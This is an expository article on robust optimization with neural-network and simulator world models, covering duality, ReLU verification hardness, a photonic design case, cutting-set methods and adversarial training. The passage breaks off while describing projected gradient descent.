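# Robust optimization when the world model is a neural network or a simulator

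## Why worst-case constraints are easy for some models and hard for neural ones

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for finding decisions that stay acceptable under every disturbance in a stated set. An engineer designing a bridge does not know the exact load it will carry, but can often give a range for it. A robust design holds for every load in that range. Stochastic optimization, the main alternative, needs a probability distribution over loads, which is often unavailable. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) dates the first published study to 1973. Interest grew sharply in the late 1990s as algorithms for convex problems improved, and researchers have since applied the method in finance, energy, supply chains and healthcare.

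Every robust optimization problem contains a world model, a mathematical or learned description of what happens after an action. In textbook cases the model is a few linear equations, but in other applications it is a neural network trained on data, or a physics simulator that engineers can run but cannot write as a short formula. For the textbook models, a technique called duality converts the requirement that an action be safe for every disturbance into a problem that ordinary software can solve. This conversion does not work for a neural network, and finding the worst disturbance is itself a hard problem.

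### The constraint and the search inside it

A robust constraint has the form

f(x, z) ≤ 0 for all z in Z.

Here x is the decision, z is the disturbance, and the uncertainty set Z contains the disturbances against which the decision must be safe. The function f comes from the world model and measures harm, with any value above zero being unacceptable. The planner chooses Z and must fix x before knowing z. The guarantee covers only disturbances in Z, so a bridge designed to withstand a stated range of loads can still collapse under a load outside that range.

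When z varies continuously, this constraint stands for infinitely many inequalities, one for each disturbance. A single inequality is equivalent to all of them:

max over z in Z of f(x, z) ≤ 0.

The maximum on the left, taken with x held fixed, is the inner maximization. It searches for the disturbance that does the most harm to the decision x.

This form also handles uncertain objectives. To minimize the worst-case value of a cost that depends on z, a planner can introduce a variable t, require that the cost be at most t for all z in Z, and minimize t. This reformulation is exact, so it is enough to study constraints.

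### Removing the "for all"

Suppose a buyer has a budget of 10 and wants x₁ units of one good and x₂ units of another, neither of them negative. The expected prices are 2 and 3. The first price may move by as much as 0.5 and the second by as much as 1, so the budget constraint is

(2 + 0.5z₁)x₁ + (3 + z₂)x₂ ≤ 10 for all z with |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1.

The condition on z limits the two price movements jointly, so if one price moves all the way, the other does not move at all. Gorissen and colleagues describe a general three-step recipe for removing the "for all", and the buyer's problem is small enough to work through by hand.

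Step one rewrites the constraint in terms of its worst case. The terms without z come out in front:

2x₁ + 3x₂ + max{0.5x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ : |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1} ≤ 10.

Step two replaces the maximum by its dual. Every linear maximization problem has a companion minimization problem, and every feasible point of the companion gives an upper bound on the maximum. This fact is weak duality. For linear problems with a finite optimum, the smallest of these upper bounds is exactly equal to the maximum, which is strong duality. The companion here is

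min{t : t ≥ 0.5x₁, t ≥ x₂}.

If t is at least as large as both coefficients, then 0.5x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ is at most t(|z₁| + |z₂|), which is at most t. The bound is exact when t equals the larger coefficient, because a disturbance that puts the whole allowance on that coefficient reaches it.

Step three drops the minimum. A statement of the form "the maximum is at most 10" concerns every z, but "the minimum is at most 10" only needs one t that works, and finding one value that works is what an optimizer does anyway. So t becomes an extra variable beside x₁ and x₂:

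2x₁ + 3x₂ + t ≤ 10, t ≥ 0.5x₁, t ≥ x₂.

These three linear inequalities are the robust counterpart, a finite and solvable problem equivalent to the one with infinitely many constraints. For the purchase x = (2, 1.5), the expected cost is 4 + 4.5 = 8.5. The coefficients are 1 and 1.5, so t must be at least 1.5, which brings the total to exactly 10, and the purchase just passes. If both prices can instead move all the way at once, the worst case adds 1 + 1.5 and the total is 11, so the same purchase fails.

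The shape of Z therefore matters as much as its size. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2015), in *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, give the extra term for a whole family of such shapes, and three of them applied to the buyer's problem look like this:

| Allowed price movements | Extra cost at (2, 1.5) | Worst-case total | Most x₂ the buyer can afford with x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
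| None | 0 | 8.5 | 2 |
| \|z₁\| + \|z₂\| ≤ 1 | max(1, 1.5) = 1.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| z₁² + z₂² ≤ 1 | √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.80 | 10.30 | 1.42 |
| \|z₁\| ≤ 1 and \|z₂\| ≤ 1 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 11 | 1.25 |

In two dimensions a buyer could check the corners of Z instead of using duality, because a linear function over a set with flat sides always reaches its maximum at a corner. With 50 uncertain prices that move independently, this is impractical because the box has 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵. The robust counterpart needs about 50 extra variables and 100 extra inequalities.

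### What the recipe needs

The three steps also work for many nonlinear problems. In *An exact method for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems*, Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues give the usual sufficient condition, which is that f is convex in x and concave in z, and that Z is convex and compact. A concave function's graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points, so any local peak is also the highest point. A convex function's graph never rises above that line. Compact means closed and bounded, so that the worst case exists. Convexity in x keeps the final problem over decisions manageable, and concavity in z matters for the inner maximization.

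Ben-Tal and colleagues showed how the dual looks in this general case. In slightly simplified notation,

max over z in Z of f(x, z) = min over v of { S(v) − f⁎(v, x) },

where S(v) is the largest value of v·z over Z, and f⁎(v, x) is the smallest value of v·z − f(x, z) over all z, inside Z or not. The formula has a geometric reading. Pick a slope v and lower a plane with that slope until it touches the graph of f from above. The number −f⁎(v, x) is the height of that plane at z = 0, so S(v) − f⁎(v, x) is the highest point the plane reaches over Z. The plane lies on or above f everywhere, so this number can never be smaller than the true worst case. If f is concave in z, and a mild regularity condition holds, some plane gives the worst case exactly. The minimum over v finds it, step three drops the minimum, and v joins the decision variables as t did above.

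In this result, S depends only on the uncertainty set and f⁎ only on the model, so an analyst can work out f⁎ once and reuse it with different uncertainty sets.

Without concavity, step two fails. The planes still lie above f, so weak duality survives, but even the best plane may stay above f's true peak, so strong duality no longer holds in general. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that the resulting constraint is still usable because any x that satisfies it for some v is safe. However, the constraint is stricter than necessary, so it also excludes some safe decisions.

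### A network with three neurons

Most of the difficulty already appears in a network small enough to draw. Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: relu(t) = max(0, t). A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with this operation. The example here has one input z, one layer of three ReLU neurons, and one output:

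N(z) = relu(z) + 3·relu(−z) − 5·relu(−z − 0.5), with z between −1 and 1.

Let N(z) be a machine's predicted overshoot under disturbance z. The operator wants the smallest safety buffer b such that N(z) ≤ b for all z in [−1, 1]. This requirement is a robust constraint with f(b, z) = N(z) − b. The function f is linear in b, and the uncertainty set [−1, 1] is convex and compact. Only the condition that f be concave in z fails.

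Each ReLU switches on or off at one point, so N consists of straight pieces. From −1 to −0.5 it equals 2z + 2.5 and rises. From −0.5 to 0 it equals −3z and falls. From 0 to 1 it equals z and rises again. A function made of straight pieces is largest at the end of a piece, so four evaluations settle the matter:

| z | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(z) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest safe buffer is 1.5, and the worst disturbance is z = −0.5, in the interior of the interval.

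When a model is linear in z, a planner can extend a list of scenarios to include every point between them without changing the worst case. Gorissen and colleagues note that this does not carry over to nonlinear problems, and N is an example. Its largest value is 1 over the three scenarios −1, 0 and 1, but 1.5 over the whole interval from −1 to 1, because the maximum lies between scenarios.

The duality formula gives a valid but loose bound here. The line z + 2 lies on or above N for every real z, and its largest value on [−1, 1] is 3, so a buffer of 3 is safe. No other slope gives a smaller buffer, because N keeps climbing at slope 1 to the right of zero, and a line that stays above it everywhere must rise at least that fast. If the line only has to stay above N within [−1, 1], the flat line at height 1.5 gives the exact answer, but finding the lowest such flat line is the original problem.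 For a concave f with a known formula, someone has usually worked out f⁎ already, but for a network, computing f⁎ can be as hard as the original problem. Linear bounds that treat one neuron at a time take less computation.

### Searching for the worst case

The obvious alternative is to search for the worst disturbance by gradient ascent. The search starts from some z and repeatedly takes a small step up the slope of N, stopping if it reaches the edge of the allowed interval. From z = 0.2 the slope is 1, so the search moves right until it stops at z = 1 and returns 1 as the worst case.

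A buffer of 1 is unsafe because N exceeds 1 for every disturbance between −0.75 and −1/3, about a fifth of the interval. The run shows no sign of this because the search ended at a boundary, where the slope is still positive and no nearby disturbance does more harm.

Restarting helps in this case. Any start below zero climbs to −0.5, so a random start succeeds half the time, and ten random starts would all fail about once in a thousand tries. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, uses the same idea. But we can calculate the one-in-a-thousand figure only because we know the shape of N. For a network with thousands of inputs, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to the worst case.

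Putting the search inside a larger loop does not fix the problem either. When no tractable counterpart exists, Gorissen and colleagues recommend an adversarial approach, which solves the problem for a few scenarios, looks for a scenario that breaks the solution, adds it to the list, and repeats until it finds none. If the loop runs on N with 0.2 as the only starting scenario, it first sets b = 0.2. Gradient ascent from 0.2 finds z = 1, where N is 1, so the loop adds that scenario and sets b = 1. Gradient ascent from 0.2 then finds z = 1 again, which no longer violates the constraint, and the loop ends with the wrong buffer. The approach is sound only if the step that looks for a violation is exact. Bertsimas and colleagues use the same loop but solve that step to global optimality for a class of functions built from products of linear and concave terms. They prove that the result is optimal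 under mild conditions.

### Two kinds of error

Adversarial search gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm, because it only visits allowed disturbances and the harm at any of them cannot exceed the maximum. Relaxation gives a sound upper bound, a number proved to be no smaller than the true worst case. It replaces the function or the set with an easier one that contains it, and the maximum over something larger is at least as large.

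To guarantee N(z) ≤ b for all z, one needs to know that the maximum is at most b. A lower bound of 1 says only that b must be at least 1. An upper bound of 3 implies that b = 3 is safe. Search can refute a proposed buffer, and it does so convincingly, since it hands over the disturbance that breaks it. It cannot confirm one. Here is what the two methods together give for four proposed buffers:

| Proposed buffer | Gradient ascent from 0.2 (finds 1) | Duality bound (3) | Verdict | Truth |
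|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | violation found | no proof | unsafe | unsafe |
| 1.2 | nothing found | no proof | undecided | unsafe |
| 2 | nothing found | no proof | undecided | safe |
| 3 | nothing found | proof | safe | safe |

The person running the methods can't tell the middle two rows apart, and one of those buffers is dangerous. Finding nothing is sometimes weak evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how good the search was, which is itself in question.

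*Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes the same asymmetry in terms of sets. The outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs usually form a nonconvex set. A convex outer approximation, meaning a convex set that contains all of these outputs, is much easier to work with. If the approximation lies within the safe region, so do the true outputs. If it is loose enough to extend into the unsafe region, it gives no certificate, even when the network is safe. The paper splits the input set into parts and relaxes each part separately, which tightens the bound but requires solving more problems.

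Cutting at z = −0.5 tightens the upper bound on N from 3 to the exact maximum, 1.5. From −1 to −0.5, N is a straight line with a maximum of 1.5. From −0.5 to 1, N is V-shaped and therefore convex, so its maximum is at one of the end points, where N equals 1.5 and 1. Choosing good cuts for a large network is harder. Anderson and colleagues prove that finding the two-part split that most reduces the error of a linear relaxation is itself NP-hard.

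### How hard the exact answer is

N was easy to analyze because it has three neurons and one input, but the general problem is provably hard.

Each ReLU is either on or off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear, and checking a property takes one linear program, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their Reluplex algorithm on 45 prototype networks for the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The algorithm put off splitting neurons into cases for as long as it could, and it proved several properties of these networks without examining most of the combinations. For instance, it proved that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

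The same paper contains a proof that, in the worst case, no such shortcut is likely to be enough. Deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network's output meet a given linear condition is NP-complete. This puts it among a large class of problems for which nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm, and such an algorithm for any one of them would solve them all. The proof translates 3-SAT, the standard problem of that class, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron evaluates the clause:

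y = 1 − relu(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0, and y is 1. If all three are false, y is 0. Adding up the y values of all the clauses gives a network whose maximum output equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfiable. So anyone who could always find the network's maximum quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

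One gap remains, because a network's inputs need not be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues add a term for each input x, relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε) for some small ε, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this constraint fails to exclude x = 0.5, where the term is 0. Requiring the term to equal ε repairs the argument, because only x = 0 and x = 1 then satisfy the constraint, so the theorem still holds.

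Worst-case constraints on a neural network can be hard to check even approximately, although many other hard problems are easy to approximate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied this for classifiers in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. A verifier computes a radius within which no change to an input can change the network's answer. This radius can be smaller than the minimum distortion, which is the smallest change that does change the answer. They proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor better than about ln n of the minimum distortion for a network with n neurons, when changes are measured by the sum of their absolute sizes. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. This limit applies to the worst network of each size. On small networks where the exact answer was available, their own fast method came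 within a factor of two to three of it and ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact verifier Reluplex.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard even to approximate a network's maximum output, the quantity in the buffer problem, within any multiplicative factor. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method for computing sound upper bounds is therefore arbitrarily loose on some networks.

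Froese and colleagues also show how the running time grows with the size of the network. The method used above on N, which lists the straight pieces and checks each, works for any ReLU network. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, its running time is roughly n^(hd) times a modest polynomial. The exponent is 1 for N, but for a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, n^(hd) is 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no algorithm does essentially better across all networks.

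Both parts of that exponent matter. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, provided there are enough layers. The construction encodes a whole true-or-false assignment as one number in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because a ReLU network is continuous and the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the valid numbers, and the network can change its value inside those gaps. Successive layers then extract the digits one at a time and test the clauses. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and its complexity remains open for two or three.

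*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that small random changes to the weights do not remove this hardness, which addresses the concern that these constructions are too finely tuned to resemble real networks. The proof starts with a network that has one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause of a logical formula. Its maximum over a box of continuous inputs is exactly (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the fewest that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. It is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses, and the maximum in those two cases differs by an amount that grows in proportion to m. Because of this gap, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias changes the safe-or-unsafe answer with probability at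 most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore solve the original NP-hard problem with high probability.

This rules out the explanation that hardness arises only when coefficients are perfectly aligned. It does not show that networks trained on real data are usually hard, as Soltanalian explicitly notes, because an adversary still chooses the starting network. How hard trained networks are is an empirical question, and the ACAS Xu results suggest that at least some are much easier than the worst case.

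### Guaranteed safe AI

One proposal for making advanced AI systems safe also depends on finding a trustworthy upper bound on harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss the failure that matters. It proposes combining a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of acceptable effects) and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In a robust constraint, f supplies the world model, "at most 0" is the specification, and whatever bounds the inner maximization is the verifier. The paper also uses an uncertainty set for people, whose behaviour nobody can predict precisely. It suggests that the world model specify a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier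 check the specification for each.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each part of a safety guarantee, including the world model, by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from level 0, no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds. Most learned world models are trained black-box simulators, which are at level 1. Models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3.

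Verifiers are ranked from level 0 to level 10, and strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Gradient search that would cover every input given unlimited time is at level 7. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for a person to check. The argument that N(z) ≤ z + 2 ≤ 3 on [−1, 1] would qualify for level 10, though it proves something only about N.

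N may also describe the machine inaccurately, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If a plan is proved safe over n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent.

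## A photonic device designed with a physics simulator

The three-neuron network N had a known formula, so four evaluations were enough to find its true maximum. Engineers often have only a program that takes a design and returns a number. In *Robust optimization in electromagnetic scattering problems*, Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo (2007) used such a program to arrange small rods that steer an electromagnetic wave, allowing for small errors in each rod's position when the device is built. Their method uses gradient ascent to find harmful placement errors, then moves the design away from them. It lowered the estimated worst-case cost, but it cannot prove how bad the true worst case is.

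### The device and the errors

In the device, a metal waveguide feeds a 37.5 GHz wave (8 mm wavelength) into the gap between two conducting plates. Fifty identical cylinders of insulating material, each about 3 mm across, stand in the gap and scatter the wave. The designers wanted the outgoing power to be high and uniform between 30 and 60 degrees and low in every other direction. Each cylinder's position has two coordinates, so a layout p is a list of 100 numbers. The cost J(p) is the sum, over many angles, of the squared difference between the simulated power and the desired power. The same equations describe much smaller devices that steer light, so the work counts as photonics.

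To compute J, the simulator divides the device into 0.4 mm squares and solves a linear system with about 70,000 unknowns. This took about 0.7 seconds on a processor of the time. With a grid twice as coarse, the simulation no longer matched laboratory measurements well. The adjoint method computes the slope of J in all 100 coordinates in almost no extra time, because it reuses most of the work from the first solve. Estimating the slopes by nudging each coordinate separately would have taken at least 100 more simulations.

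The robust problem is

min over p of max over ‖Δp‖ ≤ Γ of J(p + Δp),

where Δp is the list of 100 placement errors, ‖Δp‖ is its ordinary Euclidean length, and Γ is 550 micrometers. J is not convex in the layout, and nothing makes it concave in the errors, so the problem has no robust counterpart of the kind duality provides.

In the laboratory, the error in each coordinate had a standard deviation of 40 micrometers. Bertsimas and colleagues wanted the uncertainty set to contain 99 percent of such errors, but its radius of 550 micrometers is larger than this requires. If the 100 errors are independent and normally distributed, a radius of about 466 micrometers covers 99 percent, and fewer than one in a million falls outside 550. Within this set, one cylinder can be 550 micrometers off if the others are perfectly placed, or all fifty can be off by about 78 micrometers each. The set does not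 include variation in the cylinders' diameters or errors in the simulator itself.

### Robust local search

The team first ignored placement errors and used gradient descent to find a good layout, with a constraint that kept the cylinders from overlapping. This reduced the cost to 0.0032. A second method, which used only cost values and no gradients, needed about 2,500 iterations to reach 0.0052, compared with about 750 for gradient descent. Such a method is still useful when a simulator doesn't provide gradients.

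Robust local search then starts from this layout and repeats a cycle that begins with the inner maximization. The algorithm runs 101 gradient ascents around the current layout p to find errors that raise the cost. One starts at p, and each of the others starts a third of the way to the edge of the error ball along one coordinate, in the direction that raises the cost. An ascent ends when it reaches a local maximum, leaves the ball or reaches its time limit.

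The algorithm stores every layout it simulates. Since an error turns one layout into another, a simulation from an earlier cycle can be reused for any later candidate within 550 micrometers of it. From the stored layouts inside the current ball, the algorithm lists as bad neighbors those whose cost is within a margin σ of the highest cost found.

The next step is to find a direction d that points away from all of them at once:

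minimize β subject to ‖d‖ ≤ 1, and d·(h − p)/‖h − p‖ ≤ β < 0 for every bad neighbor h.

When d has length 1, the left side of the second constraint is the cosine of the angle between d and the direction from p to h. A negative cosine means the angle is more than 90 degrees, and minimizing β maximizes the smallest of these angles. This is a second-order cone problem, a type of convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

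Suppose there are only two coordinates, p is at (0, 0), Γ is 1, and the bad neighbors are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). The best direction is the diagonal d = (−0.71, −0.71), which is 135 degrees from the direction of each bad neighbor.

The algorithm then moves just far enough along d for every bad neighbor to be on or outside the edge of the new ball. For a single neighbor h, the required distance is

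d·(h − p) + √((d·(h − p))² − ‖h − p‖² + Γ²).

In the example, this distance is 0.48 for (0.6, 0) and 0.26 for (0, 0.8), so the step must be 0.48, because a step of 0.26 would leave (0.6, 0) inside the ball. *Particle Swarm Metaheuristics for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty* (Hughes, Goerigk and Dokka, 2020) describes the step as the largest distance, but its formula takes the smallest.

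Sometimes no suitable direction exists. With a third bad neighbor at (−0.5, −0.5), any direction that points away from two of the neighbors points toward the third. The algorithm then reduces σ, which removes the least harmful neighbors from the list, and tries again. It stops when σ falls below a threshold and there is still no suitable direction.

### What the search achieved

The team's initial regular arrangement had an estimated worst-case cost of 0.05413. Ordinary optimization reduced the estimate to 0.00646, about twice the nominal cost of 0.0032. Then 65 cycles of robust local search reduced it by another 8 percent, to about 0.0059, while the nominal cost barely changed. The final estimate used 110,000 simulated layouts, or about 21 hours of computing at 0.7 seconds each.

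Bertsimas and colleagues report a 90 percent improvement in robustness over the regular arrangement, but ordinary optimization, which ignored errors, accounts for 88 points of it. When the team applied 10,000 random errors to each design, the robust design was at most 2 percent less sensitive than the nominal one. The experiment is good evidence that the method can handle a slow simulator with 100 variables, but weaker evidence that this device needed it.

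Robust optimization can help more on other problems. Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo also devised a two-variable polynomial as a test, and Hughes, Goerigk and Wright (2018) used it with errors of up to 0.5 in any direction in *A Largest Empty Hypersphere Metaheuristic for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty*. The polynomial's lowest value is −20.8, at (2.8, 4.0), but an error of 0.5 in the second coordinate raises it to about 29. The design with the best worst case is near (−0.18, 0.29), where the worst case is about 4.3.

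### Why the worst case has no certificate

Moving the design a small distance along d should reduce the worst-case cost. If the worst error lies on the edge of the ball, the gradient of J at that worst neighbor points directly away from p, since otherwise moving along the edge would lead to a worse error. Moving the design along d shifts this neighbor by the same amount, and the cost there falls because d makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the gradient. If the cost falls at every worst neighbor, the worst-case cost falls too.

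The argument depends on the list containing every worst neighbor. If it does, the search can stop at a robust local minimum, a design from which no small move lowers the worst-case cost. Teo developed the method further in the thesis *Nonconvex robust optimization* and writes in its abstract that the search terminates at such a point. The abstract also describes extensions to constraints and uncertain parameters, and an application to radiation therapy. Hughes and colleagues write more cautiously that when no direction is left, the algorithm assumes it has reached a robust local minimum.

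With real simulators the assumption may fail, because 101 gradient ascents can all miss the worst error. The reported worst case is then too low, and d may even point toward the neighbor that the search missed. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the search can discover worse errors late, so their estimate does not always fall from one cycle to the next. They also compared gradient ascent with random sampling around the nominal design. The highest cost among 30,000 random samples was only 96 percent of the highest cost found in 3,000 ascent steps. Gradient ascent is therefore the better search here, but both figures are lower bounds on the true maximum, and the comparison does not show how far below it they are.

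Even with a perfect inner search, the result would only be a local minimum over layouts. Hughes and colleagues developed searches that explore more widely by using a swarm of candidate designs. The searches outperformed existing heuristics, including robust local search with random restarts, in almost 80 percent of the test cases.

### Building a list of disturbances

Robust local search takes one step away from the disturbances it has found and then searches again. A more general method solves the whole design problem again each time. Its master problem finds the best design for the disturbances listed so far, and its adversary searches for a new disturbance to add. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) analyzes this method, which is the adversarial approach that Gorissen and colleagues recommend.

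*Approaches for Biobjective Integer Linear Robust Optimization* (2023) lists six names for the method, including "cutting plane approach", "outer approximation" and "scenario relaxation". According to *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015), some researchers have used it without knowing it already existed.

In a minimization problem, the master problem's optimal value is a lower bound on the optimal value of the full robust problem. A design that is safe for every disturbance is also safe for the listed ones, so the master problem minimizes over a set that includes every robust design.

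Suppose a designer chooses x to minimize the worst case of (x − z)² for z between 0 and 3, and starts with z = 1 as the only listed disturbance. With an exact adversary the loop runs as follows:

| Round | Listed z | Master's choice of x | Master value (lower bound) | Worst z for this x | True worst case of this x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 and 3 | 2.25 |

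In round 3 the two values are equal. No design can do better than 2.25, and x = 1.5 achieves it, so x = 1.5 is provably optimal and the loop can stop.

With gradient ascent as the adversary, the loop can stop too early, as it did on the network N. If the ascent always starts from z = 2.5, the loop ends in round 2 at x = 2 with an estimated worst case of 1, but the true worst case is 4. The estimate is still a lower bound on the best design's worst case, but it is not a guarantee for the design that the loop returned.

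Mutapcic and Boyd prove that the loop always ends if the adversary is exact. Suppose a disturbance violates a constraint by more than a tolerance V at the current design. Every later design must satisfy the constraint for that disturbance. If the constraint can change by at most G per unit of movement in the design, every later design must be more than V/G away from the current one. A ball of radius R in n dimensions can hold at most (2RG/V + 1)ⁿ points this far apart, so the loop must end. The printed bound lacks the factor 2 because the proof uses the diameter of a small ball as its radius, but the loop still ends with the corrected bound. The bound is extremely large for 100 variables, although the loop typically needed about ten rounds in the paper's experiments.

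The master must be solved to global optimality for its value to be a lower bound. Convexity in the design helps with this, but the proof does not require it. In the photonic problem J is nonconvex in the layout as well, so a local optimizer could not guarantee even the lower bound. Mutapcic and Boyd warn that the loop may stop too early with an approximate adversary. They recommend using the greatest available search effort for the final check, which makes an early stop less likely but does not rule it out. Kuchlbauer, Liers and Stingl also note, in *Outer approximation for mixed-integer nonlinear robust optimization*, that robust protection requires a global solution of a nonconvex adversarial problem. Their method finds one up to a tolerance, and a global solver can do the same for some models.

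### When the adversary is exact

One of Mutapcic and Boyd's examples resembles the photonic device. They chose signal weights for 40 antennas so that the array would receive signals from one direction and reject those from most others. Each antenna's position could be off by up to 0.03 wavelengths along each axis. The array's response is a sum of 40 complex numbers, each depending on one antenna's position. The size of a complex number is the largest real part it can have after a rotation. For a fixed rotation, a simple formula gives each antenna's worst position separately, so trying 36 rotations gives the worst-case response to within 0.76 percent. The loop converged in 20 rounds.

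With perfectly placed antennas, the ordinary design let through an unwanted signal of at most 0.0026, compared with at least 1 in the desired direction, but small position errors ruined this performance. The robust design let through much more with perfect placement, 0.205, but only 0.212 in the worst case. The adversary is accurate enough to guarantee the worst-case figure to within 0.76 percent. The same method does not work for the photonic device. Waves scatter repeatedly among the cylinders, so the effect of moving one depends on where the others are. Bertsimas and colleagues found that simpler models of weak scattering did not describe the real behavior.

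*Robust Optimal Network Reduction for Distribution Systems* (Mokhtari, Bagrow and colleagues, 2026) replaces a large electricity network with a smaller one whose voltages must stay within a set error of the original. In its linearized grid model, the error of a given reduction is linear in the loads, so an exact formula gives the adversary's worst case. On a real network with 8,387 nodes, planning for only two load patterns, without an adversary, removed 69.3 percent of the nodes, but errors reached about 103 times the limit on other patterns in the training data. The reduction that was robust to every mixture of the training patterns removed 49.9 percent. Its guarantee applies to the linearized model, not to the full power-flow equations.

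### Outer approximation without derivatives

Many simulators provide neither derivatives nor a structure that an exact adversary could use. *Derivative-Free Robust Optimization by Outer Approximations* (Wild, 2018) presents a version of the loop for this case, which Wild developed with Matt Menickelly. It builds on a method by Elijah Polak in which the adversary checks every disturbance in a finite set of candidates. This set grows each round and eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point in the uncertainty set. The master problem needs only an approximate solution, with a tolerance that shrinks toward zero.

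Menickelly and Wild add a way to solve the master problem without derivatives. For each listed disturbance that matters near the current design, the algorithm fits a simple model to simulated costs. Within a distance r of the design, the model's error is at most a constant times r² in value and a constant times r in slope. The algorithm uses these models to choose a step, simulates the result, and shrinks r when the models predict poorly. The theorem assumes that the cost function and its slopes vary smoothly enough, although the algorithm never computes those slopes. It does not require convexity. It shows that if the sequence of designs keeps returning arbitrarily close to some design, that design is a stationary point of the true worst-case cost, meaning it satisfies the first-order condition for a minimum.

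The algorithm found the global robust optimum of the two-variable polynomial within 250 evaluations. But its convergence guarantee applies only in the limit of an infinite run and doesn't bound the worst case after a finite number of rounds. The guarantee also depends on candidate disturbances eventually filling the uncertainty set, and Wild says that the experiments used very few candidates. Testing every combination of one positive or one negative error in each of the photonic device's 100 coordinates would take about 10³⁰ simulations.

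## Image classifiers trained against adversarial search

The photonic designers searched for harmful errors around a layout of 100 numbers. Training an image classifier poses the same kind of problem on a larger scale. The decision is a neural network's weights, often millions of numbers, and the disturbance is a small change to an image. A change that a person may not notice can make the network give a wrong answer, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Training on the adversarial examples that a search finds makes networks much harder to fool, but the search can miss failures that exist.

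### The training problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training of a resistant classifier as a robust optimization problem:

min over θ of the average over all (x, y) of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here θ is the list of weights, x is an image and y is its correct label. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The uncertainty set S contains every change δ that alters each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximization finds the change in S that gives the largest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts θ to reduce that loss. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no change in S can make the network misclassify it.

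Duality cannot remove the inner maximum, because the loss is not concave in the image. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021) also point out, in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, that the duality recipe adds variables and constraints for every training image. Standard training software cannot easily handle these because it takes gradient steps on an unconstrained loss. Mądry and colleagues therefore replace the inner maximum with a search, a method known as adversarial training.

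### Projected gradient descent

Their search was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the allowed range around the image and repeats one update:

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(slope of L at x_old) ).

The algorithm computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves the pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss lowers its negative.

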